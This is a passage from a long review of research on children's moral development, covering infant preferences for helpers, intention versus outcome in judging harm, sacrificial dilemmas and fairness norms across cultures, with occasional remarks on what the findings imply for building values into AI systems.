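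Lucca and colleagues' *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) revises one sentence of the original article, which had reported that infants who habituated were more likely to choose the helper, or the character that pushed up, than infants who did not (53.29% against 49.21%). The correction explains that the statistical effect came from the nonsocial version, in which no character helped another. Across the two versions together, habituation made no reliable difference. The original sentence could have encouraged defenders of the 2007 result, because it suggested that the babies who had properly taken in the show might have been the ones who preferred helpers. The correction removed that possible reason for doubting the study's conclusions, which did not change.

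### The case for an early preference

ManyBabies 4 used films so that every laboratory could show the same events, whereas the babies in the 2007 study saw a live show. Tan had already found that live shows produced stronger preferences than films in studies where infants chose between characters. We can't tell from this difference which result to trust. Babies may follow real puppets more easily, but live performers can also introduce small, unintended and unrecorded differences, such as moving the helper more smoothly than the hinderer.

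Defenders can also point out that helping takes many forms besides pushing a shape uphill. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports four experiments in which infants and toddlers had to work out what a character was trying to do before they could tell who had helped it. Their evaluations of two helpers varied with their developing understanding of actions as means to an end. A liking for bouncing or upward movement would not easily explain this result. The result also gives one reason why an experiment might not find a preference for helpers even if babies have one, since a baby who misses the goal sees only one object bumping into another.

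The broadest reply to the failed replication is a new meta-analysis, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, which combined 181 results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months. It found that 64% preferred prosocial characters (confidence interval 61% to 68%), with little variation by age or kind of story and no evidence of publication bias. But larger studies reported smaller effects, and live shows and films again gave different results. When effects shrink as samples grow, small studies that got positive results by chance may be raising the average considerably, so 64% is probably too high. Even if it is accurate, more than a third of infants reached for or looked more at the other character, either because they preferred it or because they were choosing more or less at random.

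If the preference exists, experiments on newborns could show whether it has to be learned. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. They played two looping cartoons of faceless grey balls side by side and recorded which one the babies watched.

| Experiment | Prosocial film | Antisocial film | Babies who looked longer at the prosocial film |
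|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approaching or avoiding | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| 2: helping or hindering on a slope | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| 3: repeat of the slope films | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

In the first two experiments, another 18 babies saw nonsocial versions, in which one ball never moved by itself, and showed no overall preference. This makes it less likely that the newborns simply liked one pattern of motion. The third experiment was a preregistered repeat, but Geraci and colleagues could not repeat the nonsocial version because the lead researcher was changing universities. In the second experiment, the preference appeared only the first time the babies saw the pair of films, but in the third it did not depend on whether they had seen the films before.

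Five-day-old babies can hardly have learned from experience that helpers are useful. Hamlin, who co-led both this research and the 2007 experiment, suggests in the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts* that the result may reveal something important about human nature. The published article is more cautious about morality. A ball that helps another uphill also moves the way the other was trying to go, while a ball that hinders moves against it, so newborns may be drawn to things that act together without any sense that one ball is helping the other. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it may be hard to rule out with films simple enough for newborns.

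The newborn result also does not fit easily with ManyBabies 4. If 78% of newborns look longer at helping, an inborn preference should still appear at six or ten months, unless it fades or reaching measures it badly. Tan found a clear effect in looking studies, which a sample of about 23 infants would usually be enough to detect. But those studies include tests of surprise as well as liking, and a baby who looks longer at a helper does not necessarily prefer it. The newborn samples were small, and all the babies came from a single hospital and were White with Italian parents. A replication by an independent laboratory that included the nonsocial version would be more informative than another pooled estimate.

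### Toddlers who help

The evidence that toddlers themselves help others is stronger. In experiments Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2006, an adult accidentally dropped an object and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. On at least some of the tasks, most 18-month-olds picked it up and handed it over. They rarely did so when the adult had thrown the object down on purpose, so they were not just fetching whatever fell. Babies of 14 months also helped with objects out of reach, but less reliably when the adult's goal was harder to work out.

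These toddlers must have understood what the adult was trying to do and been willing to help. They need not have thought that they ought to help. A toddler may help with the peg because she enjoys joining in or likes handing things to people, whether or not she would blame her brother for leaving it. Whether children think that people have a duty to help strangers is a separate question, and researchers can ask them only once they can talk.

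### Fast and slow decisions between three and ten

Once children can follow the rules of a game, researchers can also test whether their kindness is intuitive or deliberate. In *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026) studied 537 Italian-speaking children aged three to ten from kindergartens and primary schools in Milan. They randomly assigned each child to answer either within ten seconds or after at least ten seconds, expecting hurried children to rely on intuition and delayed children to deliberate. The instructions had no time limit.

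In one game, a child had four sweets and could put none, two or four of them into a bowl shared with three other players. The researchers doubled the contents and divided them equally. A child who put in two sweets therefore got one back, losing a sweet while the group gained two. In a second game, the child could give sweets away. In a third, telling the truth earned the child one sweet and a partner three, while lying reversed the amounts. In a fourth, the child could accept a partner's proposed division of four sweets or refuse it and leave both with nothing. The other players were fictitious, but the children believed they were real. Each child also answered two dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five.

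Margoni and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, and combined those answers into a prosociality score. Contributing, giving and telling the truth raised the score. So did accepting a stingy offer, because refusing it would have left the partner with fewer sweets. This definition is debatable, since a child who refuses one sweet out of four to protest against greed scores lower than a child who accepts it.

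At age three, children who had to hurry scored 0.66 higher for prosociality on this standardised scale than children who had to wait. The scores of children who had to wait rose by about 0.09 with each year of age, while those of hurried children showed no detectable change. The gap narrowed by about 0.11 a year, so it would close at around age nine, and the researchers found no reliable difference among nine- and ten-year-olds.

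"No detectable change" doesn't rule out some change. The best estimate for hurried children was a fall of 0.03 points a year, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01. A fall of 0.07 a year would add up to about half a point between the ages of three and ten. However, a separate statistical comparison favoured the model with no change by nearly nine to one.

The combined score also hides differences between the games. Speed mattered most for honesty. At age three, hurried children lied about 41 percentage points less often than delayed children. With age, lying became less common among delayed children and more common among hurried ones, until the difference vanished at about nine. Speed had no detectable effect on giving sweets away outright, and delayed children gave no more as they got older. Hurried children's prosociality was therefore stable on average even though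 their honesty declined, so a developer would be wrong to take the average as evidence that children keep a fast, settled commitment to truthfulness.

It is also unclear how far a ten-second limit isolates intuition. Without time pressure, adults making hard choices between two kidney patients could give their usual answer in about nine seconds. Margoni and colleagues had no group that answered at its own pace, so they cannot say which condition was closer to children's ordinary behaviour. They did check whether hurrying had confused the youngest children. Only 2% of children failed a comprehension check, and the main result held when the three- and four-year-olds were excluded.

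### Why stability does not show that an intuition is innate

Margoni and colleagues initially hoped to test the nativist account, that quick prosociality is inborn, against the social heuristics hypothesis. On the latter hypothesis, people learn in everyday life that cooperation usually benefits them, because they meet the same people repeatedly, and cooperating becomes an automatic habit. When they have time to reflect, they may notice that a game with an anonymous stranger is different and that they would lose nothing by keeping the sweets.

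These accounts can predict the same results. A three-year-old has had three years to learn that cooperation is beneficial, often in a family that rewards it. If kindergarten and school resemble home in this respect, the habit should persist, just as an inborn tendency would. A learned habit might weaken if school were more competitive, or grow stronger if children practised cooperating in more settings. The stable average the researchers found therefore fits both an inborn tendency and a learned habit that later experience keeps reinforcing. While revising the article, they concluded that their design could not separate the two explanations and dropped their original predictions.

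Studying children from more varied homes would help, as would following the same children when they move to a very different school. The Milan study tested children of different ages at one time, so it also cannot show why older children showed more delayed prosociality. They may have become better at applying moral rules, or their teachers may have spent several years telling them to share.

### What an early liking for helpers could anchor

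The infant studies give limited support for age stability. Meta-analyses find no clear change in the preference for prosocial characters over the first two or three years, but ManyBabies 4 casts doubt on whether babies show this preference at all in the best-known test. Toddlers' helping is better established. The Milan study extends the evidence for quick prosocial behaviour to age ten, but the pattern may not continue beyond that. Margoni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which time pressure made adolescents more selfish, whereas meta-analyses of adults find that relying on intuition generally makes them more cooperative.

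Evidence for the other kinds of stability is weaker. ManyBabies 4 tested infants on five continents and found no evidence of a shared preference, while the newborns and the older children came from two Italian cities. Researchers usually record one choice per infant, which cannot show whether the same baby would choose the helper again the next day. Children's fast and delayed answers converged at nine or ten, which is at least compatible with reflective stability, because time to think did not make those children less prosocial. But ten seconds without new information is a weak test of reflection, and the children were deciding what to do with sweets, not judging what was right.

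This evidence could support at most a weak presumption that, other things being equal, it is better to help someone towards a harmless goal than to obstruct them. If a reward model consistently scored gratuitous obstruction above help, developers would have reason to look for a fault, though most annotators would probably have caught the problem anyway. Proposals to build AI values on an early moral core would need something more specific, because in most hard cases other things are not equal. The climber on the hill wants only to reach the top, and nobody is worse off if it does. If it were climbing to steal another character's food, a preference for whoever pushed it up would be a poor guide to who was in the right.

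## Judging harm: intention, outcome and sacrificing one to save several

Most adults would excuse someone who helped a thief up a hill without knowing he was a thief. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists believed that young children would not. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* (Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin, 2018) describes their main evidence, Piaget's story of the broken cups. Piaget's participants did not judge a disobedient child who broke one cup more harshly than a well-meaning child who broke 15 until they were eight to ten years old. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intention shift, in which children at first judge an act mainly by what it causes and later mainly by what the person meant to do.

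Piaget thought children's idea of morality itself changes. On his account, young children learn right and wrong from adults, who punish them when things get broken, so they come to see damage as the sign of wrongdoing. They start to judge by intention once they are used to cooperating with other children as equals.

The cups are a poor test of this idea, because the number of broken cups and the child's intention change together, and neither child meant to break anything. Later researchers used cleaner cases. For example, in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) read children stories about accidents and failed attempts. In an accident, a person means well but causes harm, as when Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror. In a failed attempt, a person means harm but causes none, as when Cliff throws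 a ball at the mirror and it lands in the box.

If a four-year-old says that Jack is naughty, she may have any of several reasons:

- Her values may differ from an adult's. She thinks that breaking things is what makes people naughty, and she will acquire a different idea of wrongness later.
- She may not understand other minds well enough to work out what Jack was trying to do.
- She may lack inhibition, the ability to hold back a first response. She knows that Jack meant well but cannot set aside her reaction to the broken mirror.
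- The test may have confused her.

If the child blames Jack for an accident because her values differ from adults', then people come to value forgiving accidents as they grow up. If she blames him because she can't follow his thoughts or hold back her reaction, her answer reflects her stage of development rather than her values. If the test confused her, her answer reflects a problem with the test.

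*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding, 2016) explains why accidents should be harder to judge than failed attempts. Harm provokes an immediate negative reaction to whoever caused it. To excuse that person, a child has to work out what they intended and then hold the reaction back. A failed attempt harms nobody, so the child only has to understand the bad intention. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that largely fit this account, in which adults judged stories while doing another mentally demanding task. These adults could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged accidents more harshly than undistracted adults did. Their judgments of failed attempts did not change.

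### How much of the shift comes from the test

Two experiments that psychologists often cite as evidence of outcome-based judgment asked a strange question. In one, by Philip Zelazo and colleagues, a girl wanted to stroke an animal called a dax but accidentally hit it. The researchers asked, "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?" Even someone who cared only about intentions could sensibly say no, because hitting animals is not okay. About 81% of children aged three to five judged purely by outcome, and so did 75% of adults. In the other experiment, by Charles Helwig and colleagues, a boy might give his friend a tarantula when he meant to give him a puppy, and 92% of adults judged purely by outcome. Yet none of the adults in either experiment wanted to punish an accident, so they clearly cared about intentions and had answered a question about the act itself.

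In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew repeated both experiments with 169 people, adults and children aged four to eight. They got the same results when they asked the original question. When they asked instead whether the girl was good, bad or just okay, children aged four to five gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and children from five or six upwards judged mainly by intention. The new version also left out a description of the girl's character, and this omission might have been expected to make her intentions less obvious. So the wording explains a lot of the original results, but not why the youngest children still gave outcomes more weight than the older ones did.

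The way a story is told can also affect how children judge it. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (Hilton and Kuhlmeier, 2019) describes an experiment in which three-year-olds tended to base their judgment on the first bad thing they heard, whether it was an intention or an outcome. Hilton and Kuhlmeier also argue that intentions are harder to follow in spoken stories than in live action, because the child has to remember what a character wanted instead of seeing him reach for it.

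Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin therefore used live puppets. A duck struggled to open a heavy box with a toy inside. One rabbit, the failed helper, joined in, but the box stayed shut. Another rabbit, the failed hinderer, slammed the lid, but the duck got the toy anyway. Children then said which rabbit was nicer and which should get in trouble. A child who judged by outcomes would favour the hinderer. One group of children saw the hinderer slam the lid once, and another group saw it slam the lid three times, to match the helper's three attempts to open it. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the helper, and guessing would give 50%.

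| Age and question | Hinderer slams the lid once | Hinderer slams the lid three times |
|---|---|---|
| Three: which is nicer? | 60% | 79% |
| Three: which should get in trouble? | 63% | 79% |
| Four: which is nicer? | 90% | 94% |
| Four: which should get in trouble? | 90% | 94% |

After seeing the single slam, three-year-olds answered almost at random, while four-year-olds strongly favoured the helper. When the hinderer's aim was plainer, three-year-olds gave the same answer as four-year-olds. If three-year-olds valued good intentions all along, their answers about the single slam didn't reflect their values, and the four-year-olds' answers were a better guide to what the younger children valued. A developer who saw only the results for the single slam would probably conclude, wrongly in that case, that children start to value good intentions at about four.

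This interpretation is plausible, but the two groups of three-year-olds differed by less than two standard errors on each question, so the improvement could be due to chance. A rabbit that slams the lid three times also behaves worse, besides showing its intention more clearly. And the children didn't have to excuse anyone for causing harm, because the failed helper did not shut the box. The experiment shows that three-year-olds can give a bad intention more weight than a good outcome, but not that they would forgive Jack for breaking the mirror.

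Some experiments find that babies also respond to intentions. Eight-month-olds reached for a helper who failed rather than a hinderer who succeeded, and they showed no preference between a helper who succeeded and one who failed. If babies judge by intentions, preschoolers by outcomes and older children by intentions again, development is U-shaped. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* argues that a way of judging is unlikely to appear, vanish and return. On this view, preschoolers still care about intentions, as babies do, but when they answer a spoken question, their inhibition is too weak to suppress the answer that the outcome suggests.

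The argument depends heavily on the infant experiments. They belong to the same line of research as the hill experiment, in which ManyBabies 4 found no preference for helpers. Five-month-olds also showed no preference whenever either puppet had failed. If the infant results are wrong, there is no U-shape, only a gradual increase in the weight children give to intentions, which starts earlier than Piaget thought.

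### Wrongness and punishment

Even adults don't always put intentions first. Imagine two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a hot car while they buy groceries. One baby survives because the car's vents happen to stay open, but the other dies. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) found that adults judge how wrong an act is mostly by what the person intended and believed, but also consider the harm when deciding how much to punish. Adults would therefore tend to say that the nannies acted equally wrongly, but would punish the second far more.

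Cushman and colleagues looked for the same difference in 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard about one accident and one failed attempt, and said whether each character was "a bad, naughty" boy or girl and whether he or she should be punished. The researchers set aside answers from children who had misunderstood what the character wanted or did, which removed 28% of the four-year-olds' answers but made little difference to the results. These are the children's first answers to the first story they heard:

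| Story | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

Like adults, the children gave outcomes more weight when deciding on punishment. This difference was absent at age four, appeared at five and grew until eight. In the first stories, older children condemned accidents much less than younger ones did, but about 70% of children at every age condemned failed attempts. Four-year-olds therefore already disapproved of bad intentions, and between four and eight children became more willing to excuse harm when the intention was good.

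Cushman and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new idea of wrongness, based on intentions, which then limits whom they are willing to punish. Two results support this. Children's answers about naughtiness statistically accounted for 75% of the link between age and punishing accidents, while their answers about punishment accounted for only 28% of the link between age and calling accidents naughty. Children were also less likely to want to punish an accident if they were first asked whether the character was naughty (30%, compared with 52% of those asked about punishment first). Asking about punishment first made almost no difference to answers about naughtiness. The order of the questions had no such effect on four-year-olds.

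This is the best evidence that children's moral ideas change, and not just their understanding of minds or their inhibition. Both questions require a child to know what Jack wanted and to hold back a reaction to the broken mirror. If those abilities were all that improved, children should start to excuse Jack on both questions at the same time.

Nobes and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that children may treat a question about punishment as a question about what parents will do. Parents see the broken mirror but cannot see what Jack intended, and many children have been told off for accidents. Older children might know more about how parents behave without having a different view of what Jack deserves. The Boston study also compared children of different ages at one time instead of following the same children as they grew, so its claim that ideas about naughtiness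 change first is a statistical inference. Its age pattern also depended on the order of the stories. In the second story, judgments of failed attempts differed with age, but judgments of accidents did not.

Young children may also expect people to be more careful. Throwing a ball near a mirror is risky, even if the thrower is aiming at a box. Hilton and Kuhlmeier describe a study in which three-year-olds blamed people less for accidents that nobody could have foreseen than for deliberate harm. Only six- and seven-year-olds made the same allowance for accidents that the person should have seen coming. A child who condemns the thrower may therefore share the adult view that carelessness is wrong, but set a stricter standard of care. Something similar may happen late in life. Kupfer and colleagues report that when people over about 60 condemn accidents more harshly, they also tend to see more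 negligence in them.

*Inter-group trade-off between intentions and outcomes in children's forgiveness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how children forgive when they are the victims. An adult stained the paintings of 178 Chinese children aged four to six, either by accident or on purpose. Another adult then said the stain had either ruined the painting or made it more beautiful, and each child could share up to ten flowers with the adult who had stained it. Children gave an average of 7.4 flowers for an accident that spoiled the painting and 6.1 for a deliberate stain that improved it, so intention outweighed outcome. Outcome still mattered, because a deliberate stain that spoiled the painting earned only 4.2. However, the adult who had the accident also said it was all her fault, while the adult who acted on purpose laughed, so some of the extra flowers may have rewarded the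 apology. In a second experiment, children paid more attention to intentions when the culprit belonged to their own group and more to outcomes when the culprit was an outsider.

An AI system that learned from these children's views on punishment would be harsher on accidents than one that learned from their views on naughtiness. The training data would therefore need to record which question the children were answering.

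### How much intention counts in ten societies

Most of the children in these studies lived in Vancouver, Boston or eastern England. If people everywhere ended up judging mainly by intention, the shift might be a normal part of growing up. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether adults everywhere judge this way in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. They questioned 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

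Each person heard four stories, in which a man hit somebody, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Depending on the version, he acted deliberately, acted by accident, had a motive or had a reason not to do it. People used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, how much he should be punished or rewarded and how it would affect his reputation.

Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of a harsher rating. For example, if half of people would rate an accident as at least "bad" (odds of 1 to 1), about 83% would rate the deliberate act that way (odds of 5 to 1). But the effect varied between societies. Based on the spread that Barrett and colleagues estimated, the odds would be about three times as high in a society one standard deviation below the average, and about eight times as high in one a standard deviation above it. The effect was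 largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. On Yasawa Island in Fiji and among the Himba, who herd cattle in southern Africa, intention had no significant overall effect.

The effect of intention also depended on the offence. Intention multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning a well and only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Societies differed most in how much intention mattered when the offence was theft.

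Some excuses were accepted in many more societies than others. In a second set of stories, a man hit someone for various reasons. Nearly every society largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa were also much more lenient if he was mentally ill or wrongly believed that he was stopping a fight, but on Yasawa these reasons made no difference. No society excused him if he believed that hitting weak people is good for them.

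Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, later argued that these results do not divide the world into societies that consider intentions and societies that ignore them. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster on a community whether or not the couple knew they were related. But they expect an apology and repayment for a bucket broken by accident, and a village assembly and extra damages for one broken on purpose. Americans also disregard intention when judging somebody who breaks a speed limit. Context can also change what counts as an accident. Where water is scarce, putting anything in a shared well may seem reckless, so people may condemn a man for failing to check a substance he thought was harmless.

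In the ten-society study, the weight given to intention varied about as much between societies (0.26) as between offences (0.25), and particular combinations of society and offence added a similar amount of variation (0.23), so both culture and context matter. Barrett and Saxe support their argument with a less relevant comparison from the same study, in which the interaction between society and type of offence was more than twice as large as the interaction between society and intention. The larger interaction measures how harshly each society judges each offence, not how much intention matters.

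An experiment in Fiji suggests that people who give intention little weight can still take it into account. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidents more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But prompting them to think about thoughts changed their judgments more than it changed the other groups'.

So the Boston children may have been learning how much intention counts in the United States, rather than a standard that all adults share. If developers wanted a stable principle for judging harm, "self-defence can excuse a blow" would have better cross-cultural support than "an honest mistake excuses the person who made it".

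### Sacrificing one to save several

People accept deliberate harm in cases of self-defence and necessity because of what it prevents. Sacrificial dilemmas test the limits of that acceptance. In the switch dilemma, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram. As Buon and colleagues explain, most adults say they would pull the lever but would not push the man, even though either action would kill one person and save five.

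The dilemmas differ in two ways. Pushing the man uses him as a means, because the plan works only if the tram hits him, whereas pulling the lever would save the five even if the side track were empty. Pushing also involves touching him. Cushman and colleagues cite experiments in which people are more willing to drop a man in front of the tram with a switch than to push him by hand. Both acts use him as a means, so physical contact must matter too. The researchers suggest that adults keep an early, automatic dislike of typical bad acts such as pushing. Adults show physical signs of aversion even when they only pretend to do harm, for instance by hitting a plastic doll against a table.

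If this dislike develops early, young children should also distinguish between pulling a lever and pushing someone. Few researchers have asked them, partly because the dilemmas are complicated. Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian reported in 2010 that most children aged three to five approved of hurting one person to save five if nobody had to touch the victim, but were much less willing to approve if someone had to push the victim. Children's judgments don't simply become more like adults' as they get older. In experiments that Monica Bucciarelli published in 2015, girls in their fifth year of school were more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several. She had too few men to make the same comparison for boys.

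Adults in many countries also distinguish between the two acts. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, 70,000 people in 42 countries judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas and a third, the loop. In the loop, a lever diverts the tram onto a side track that leads back to the five, and the tram stops only because it hits a man on the way. Pulling the lever uses him as a means, but nobody touches him. In every country, people found the switch most acceptable, the loop less so and the footbridge least, which suggests that using a person and touching him both make a sacrifice less acceptable. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, and was lower, especially for the footbridge, where people have little freedom to choose new friends and partners.

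These participants had found the dilemmas on a website, so they were not a cross-section of their countries. People without regular internet access may answer differently. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua. The pattern across countries would have suggested low acceptance, because life in small-scale societies tends to revolve around relatives and neighbours people know well.

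Wording could affect these answers as much as it affected judgments of the girl and the dax. A four-year-old who says that it is not okay to push the man may mean only that pushing is naughty, not that the five should be left to die. She may also doubt that one man could stop a tram. Asking about the person instead of the act would not solve the problem, because people can judge the two differently. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults thought badly of someone who *wanted* to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing to be right.

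Wording is less of a problem when researchers compare the lever with the push. If they ask the same question about both, any tendency to say no affects both answers, so the gap between them must come from something in the stories. Wording can still shift the overall level of approval, which also varies with age and country. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that adults often change their ratings of individual dilemmas within about a week. A system that learned from these judgments would therefore have better grounds for ranking the push below the lever than for deciding how many lives would justify either.

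## Fairness and honesty: how children come to follow local norms

Few children will ever have to weigh one life against five, but nearly all of them have to share sweets. They usually agree that everyone should get a fair share, and then argue about what a fair share is. Researchers who study such arguments mostly work with three principles, which *From principles to practice* defines roughly as follows:

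- Equality: everybody gets the same.
- Merit: people who contributed more get more.
- Need: people who have less, or require more, get more.

Psychologists also study how children react to their own share. Children show aversion to receiving less if they are willing to give something up to avoid ending up with less than a peer, and aversion to receiving more if they are willing to do the same to avoid ending up with more.

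Suppose Ana and Ben earn six sweets by picking apples. Ana picked twice as many apples as Ben, but Ben has had no lunch. No way of dividing the sweets can be equal, reward each of them in proportion to their work, and give more to the one in greater need.

| Ana's sweets | Ben's sweets | Equality | Merit | Need | Objects if averse to receiving less | Objects if averse to receiving more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
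| 3 | 3 | Satisfied | Violated | Violated | Nobody | Nobody |
| 4 | 2 | Violated | Satisfied | Violated | Ben | Ana |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Violated | Satisfied | Ana | Ben |
| 0 | 0 | Satisfied | Violated | Violated | Nobody | Nobody |

Throwing all the sweets away, as in the last row, leaves everyone equal, so neither aversion gives anyone a reason to object. Researchers usually measure the two aversions by giving children this option.

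### Receiving less and receiving more

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other while an experimenter set out treats for both. One child, the actor, could accept or reject the division, and rejecting it left both children with nothing. Every actor faced some equal divisions of one treat each. Some actors also faced divisions that gave them one treat and their partner four, while the others faced the reverse. The researchers inferred an aversion to unequal divisions only if children rejected them more often than equal ones, so a general tendency to reject divisions would not count.

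Rejecting a division is never generous in this game, because neither player then gets any of the treats. The partner loses four treats if the actor rejects a division of one for the actor and four for the partner, and loses one if the amounts are reversed.

Children in all seven countries came to reject divisions that gave them less, by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada but not until about ten in Mexico. This tendency grew stronger with age everywhere except Mexico. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also come to reject divisions that gave them more, and they did so several years later.

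The reaction that all seven societies shared may have little to do with fairness. Children may apply a norm of equal division to their own case first, or they may not want a rival to get ahead. Earlier experiments with American children suggested that spite was the motive. Rivalry could also explain why the reaction appeared late in Mexico. The children there came from a small Maya community and most of the pairs already knew each other, so they may have competed less. An AI system that learned from these rejections could not determine whether the children were acting from a sense of justice or a dislike of losing.

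Giving up an advantage is better evidence that children care about fairness. Blake told the Harvard Gazette that when the researchers asked children in Boston why they had done it, "they said it was not fair". But their partner was sitting opposite, so they may also have been protecting their reputation. Societies in which people often trade with strangers may also develop stronger norms of equal division, which children there pick up. The results from Uganda don't fit a simple contrast between Western societies and others, although the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Blake and colleagues point out that children who keep an advantage may still learn to refuse one in adolescence or adulthood.

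### Punishing other people's selfishness

Children's own shares matter less when they judge how somebody else has divided the treats. McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. In each of 12 rounds, the participant learned how one absent child had divided six treats with another. The divider had kept three treats in half the rounds and all six in the other half. The participant could let the division stand or cancel it, which left both absent children with nothing. Only some participants had to give up one of their own treats to cancel a division.

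Children in every country cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones, but the size of the difference varied widely. A selfish division multiplied the odds of punishment by about 50 in Canada and by less than 2 in Uganda. Children in Canada and the United States were less willing to intervene when they had to give something up to do so. This made no reliable difference in India, Peru or Vanuatu, and it made Ugandan children target selfish divisions more selectively. The researchers speculate that Ugandan norms may discourage meddling in a dispute unless one has something at stake.

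In Canada, India, Peru and the United States, older children distinguished more sharply between selfish and equal divisions than younger ones did. In Vanuatu, older children distinguished less sharply, probably because of where the participants lived. The younger ones came disproportionately from urban Efate, where children often punished selfishness, and the older ones from rural Tanna, where children seldom punished anyone.

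Apart from equality, the two kinds of round also differ in what the other child loses if the division is cancelled. Cancelling an equal division takes three treats from a child who did nothing wrong, while cancelling a selfish one takes nothing from that child, who was going to get nothing anyway. Some participants may have been trying to spare the other child, which would still be a moral concern, but about harm rather than fairness.

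After the game, McAuliffe and colleagues asked children in every country except Vanuatu about the right way to divide six items. An equal split was chosen by 94%, and 96% said that keeping all six was not OK. These figures may be a little high, because the children had just spent 12 rounds comparing equal and selfish divisions. Support for the equal split was lower in India and Uganda than in some of the other countries, but the countries did not differ reliably in condemning someone who kept everything. The norm against taking everything therefore has better cross-cultural support than the norm of equal shares.

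Some of these children lived in the same parts of Peru and India where Blake and colleagues had found no aversion to receiving more. Children there punished others for keeping everything, though children tested earlier had accepted a four-to-one advantage for themselves. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to take a principled stand when they are not involved. Children also gave up at most one treat to punish someone, compared with four to refuse the advantage. Six to nothing is also a more blatant inequality than four to one.

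### From equality to merit

All these experiments treat an equal division as the fair one, because none of the children had done anything to earn more. In *Fairness and the Development of Inequality Acceptance*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2010) studied cases where people's contributions differ. According to Time, about 500 Norwegian pupils aged 11 to 19 took part. The youngest, in fifth grade, preferred to divide the rewards equally. The oldest, in thirteenth grade, accepted unequal rewards if they had evidence that people had contributed unequally. According to *Concepts of fairness and inequality develop over time* (Medical Xpress, 2010), the researchers suggested that sport and other activities that reward achievement might partly explain the change. But the oldest pupils had spent eight more years at school than the youngest, and school also rewards achievement.

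Fifth-graders who favour equality probably still understand merit. *Distributive fairness during the transition to adolescence* notes that children as young as three can divide things according to contribution if they have nothing at stake themselves. Adolescents probably give more weight to merit, a principle they have known about for years. Young children also seem to regard breaches of either principle as fairly minor. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) found that 62 four-year-olds judged giving someone an unequal share, or less than she had earned, to be less serious than typical kinds of harm.

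Merit doesn't steadily replace equality as people grow up, either. In *Children and Young Adults Factor Merit Into Their Judgments*, participants judged cases in which boys or girls received fewer resources for science. Older children appealed to merit more often, and to equality less often, than both younger children and young adults. A developer who saw only the children's results might wrongly predict that adults would appeal to merit even more often.

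### How children take up the norms around them

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe enough others in their community follow it and expect them to. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, 2019) investigated whether children in different societies come to respond to such rules in the same way, even if the rules differ. They tested 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies, ranging from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to city-dwellers in Berlin and Phoenix. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous person.

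The adults first heard that either choice was OK. About 54% of the Americans then shared, compared with 20% of both the Hadza and the Shuar, who hunt and grow crops in Ecuador. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was the more correct choice, and also if more people in their society thought so. Children who heard the same message began to choose like the adults around them at about age eight, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about age ten.

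In six of the societies, other children watched a video in which a local adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. If a child had an even chance of sharing after a neutral message, the estimated effects would raise that chance to about 81% after the generous message and lower it to about 27% after the selfish one. A statistical model in which children's responsiveness developed the same way in all six societies fitted the data better than one that allowed for differences.

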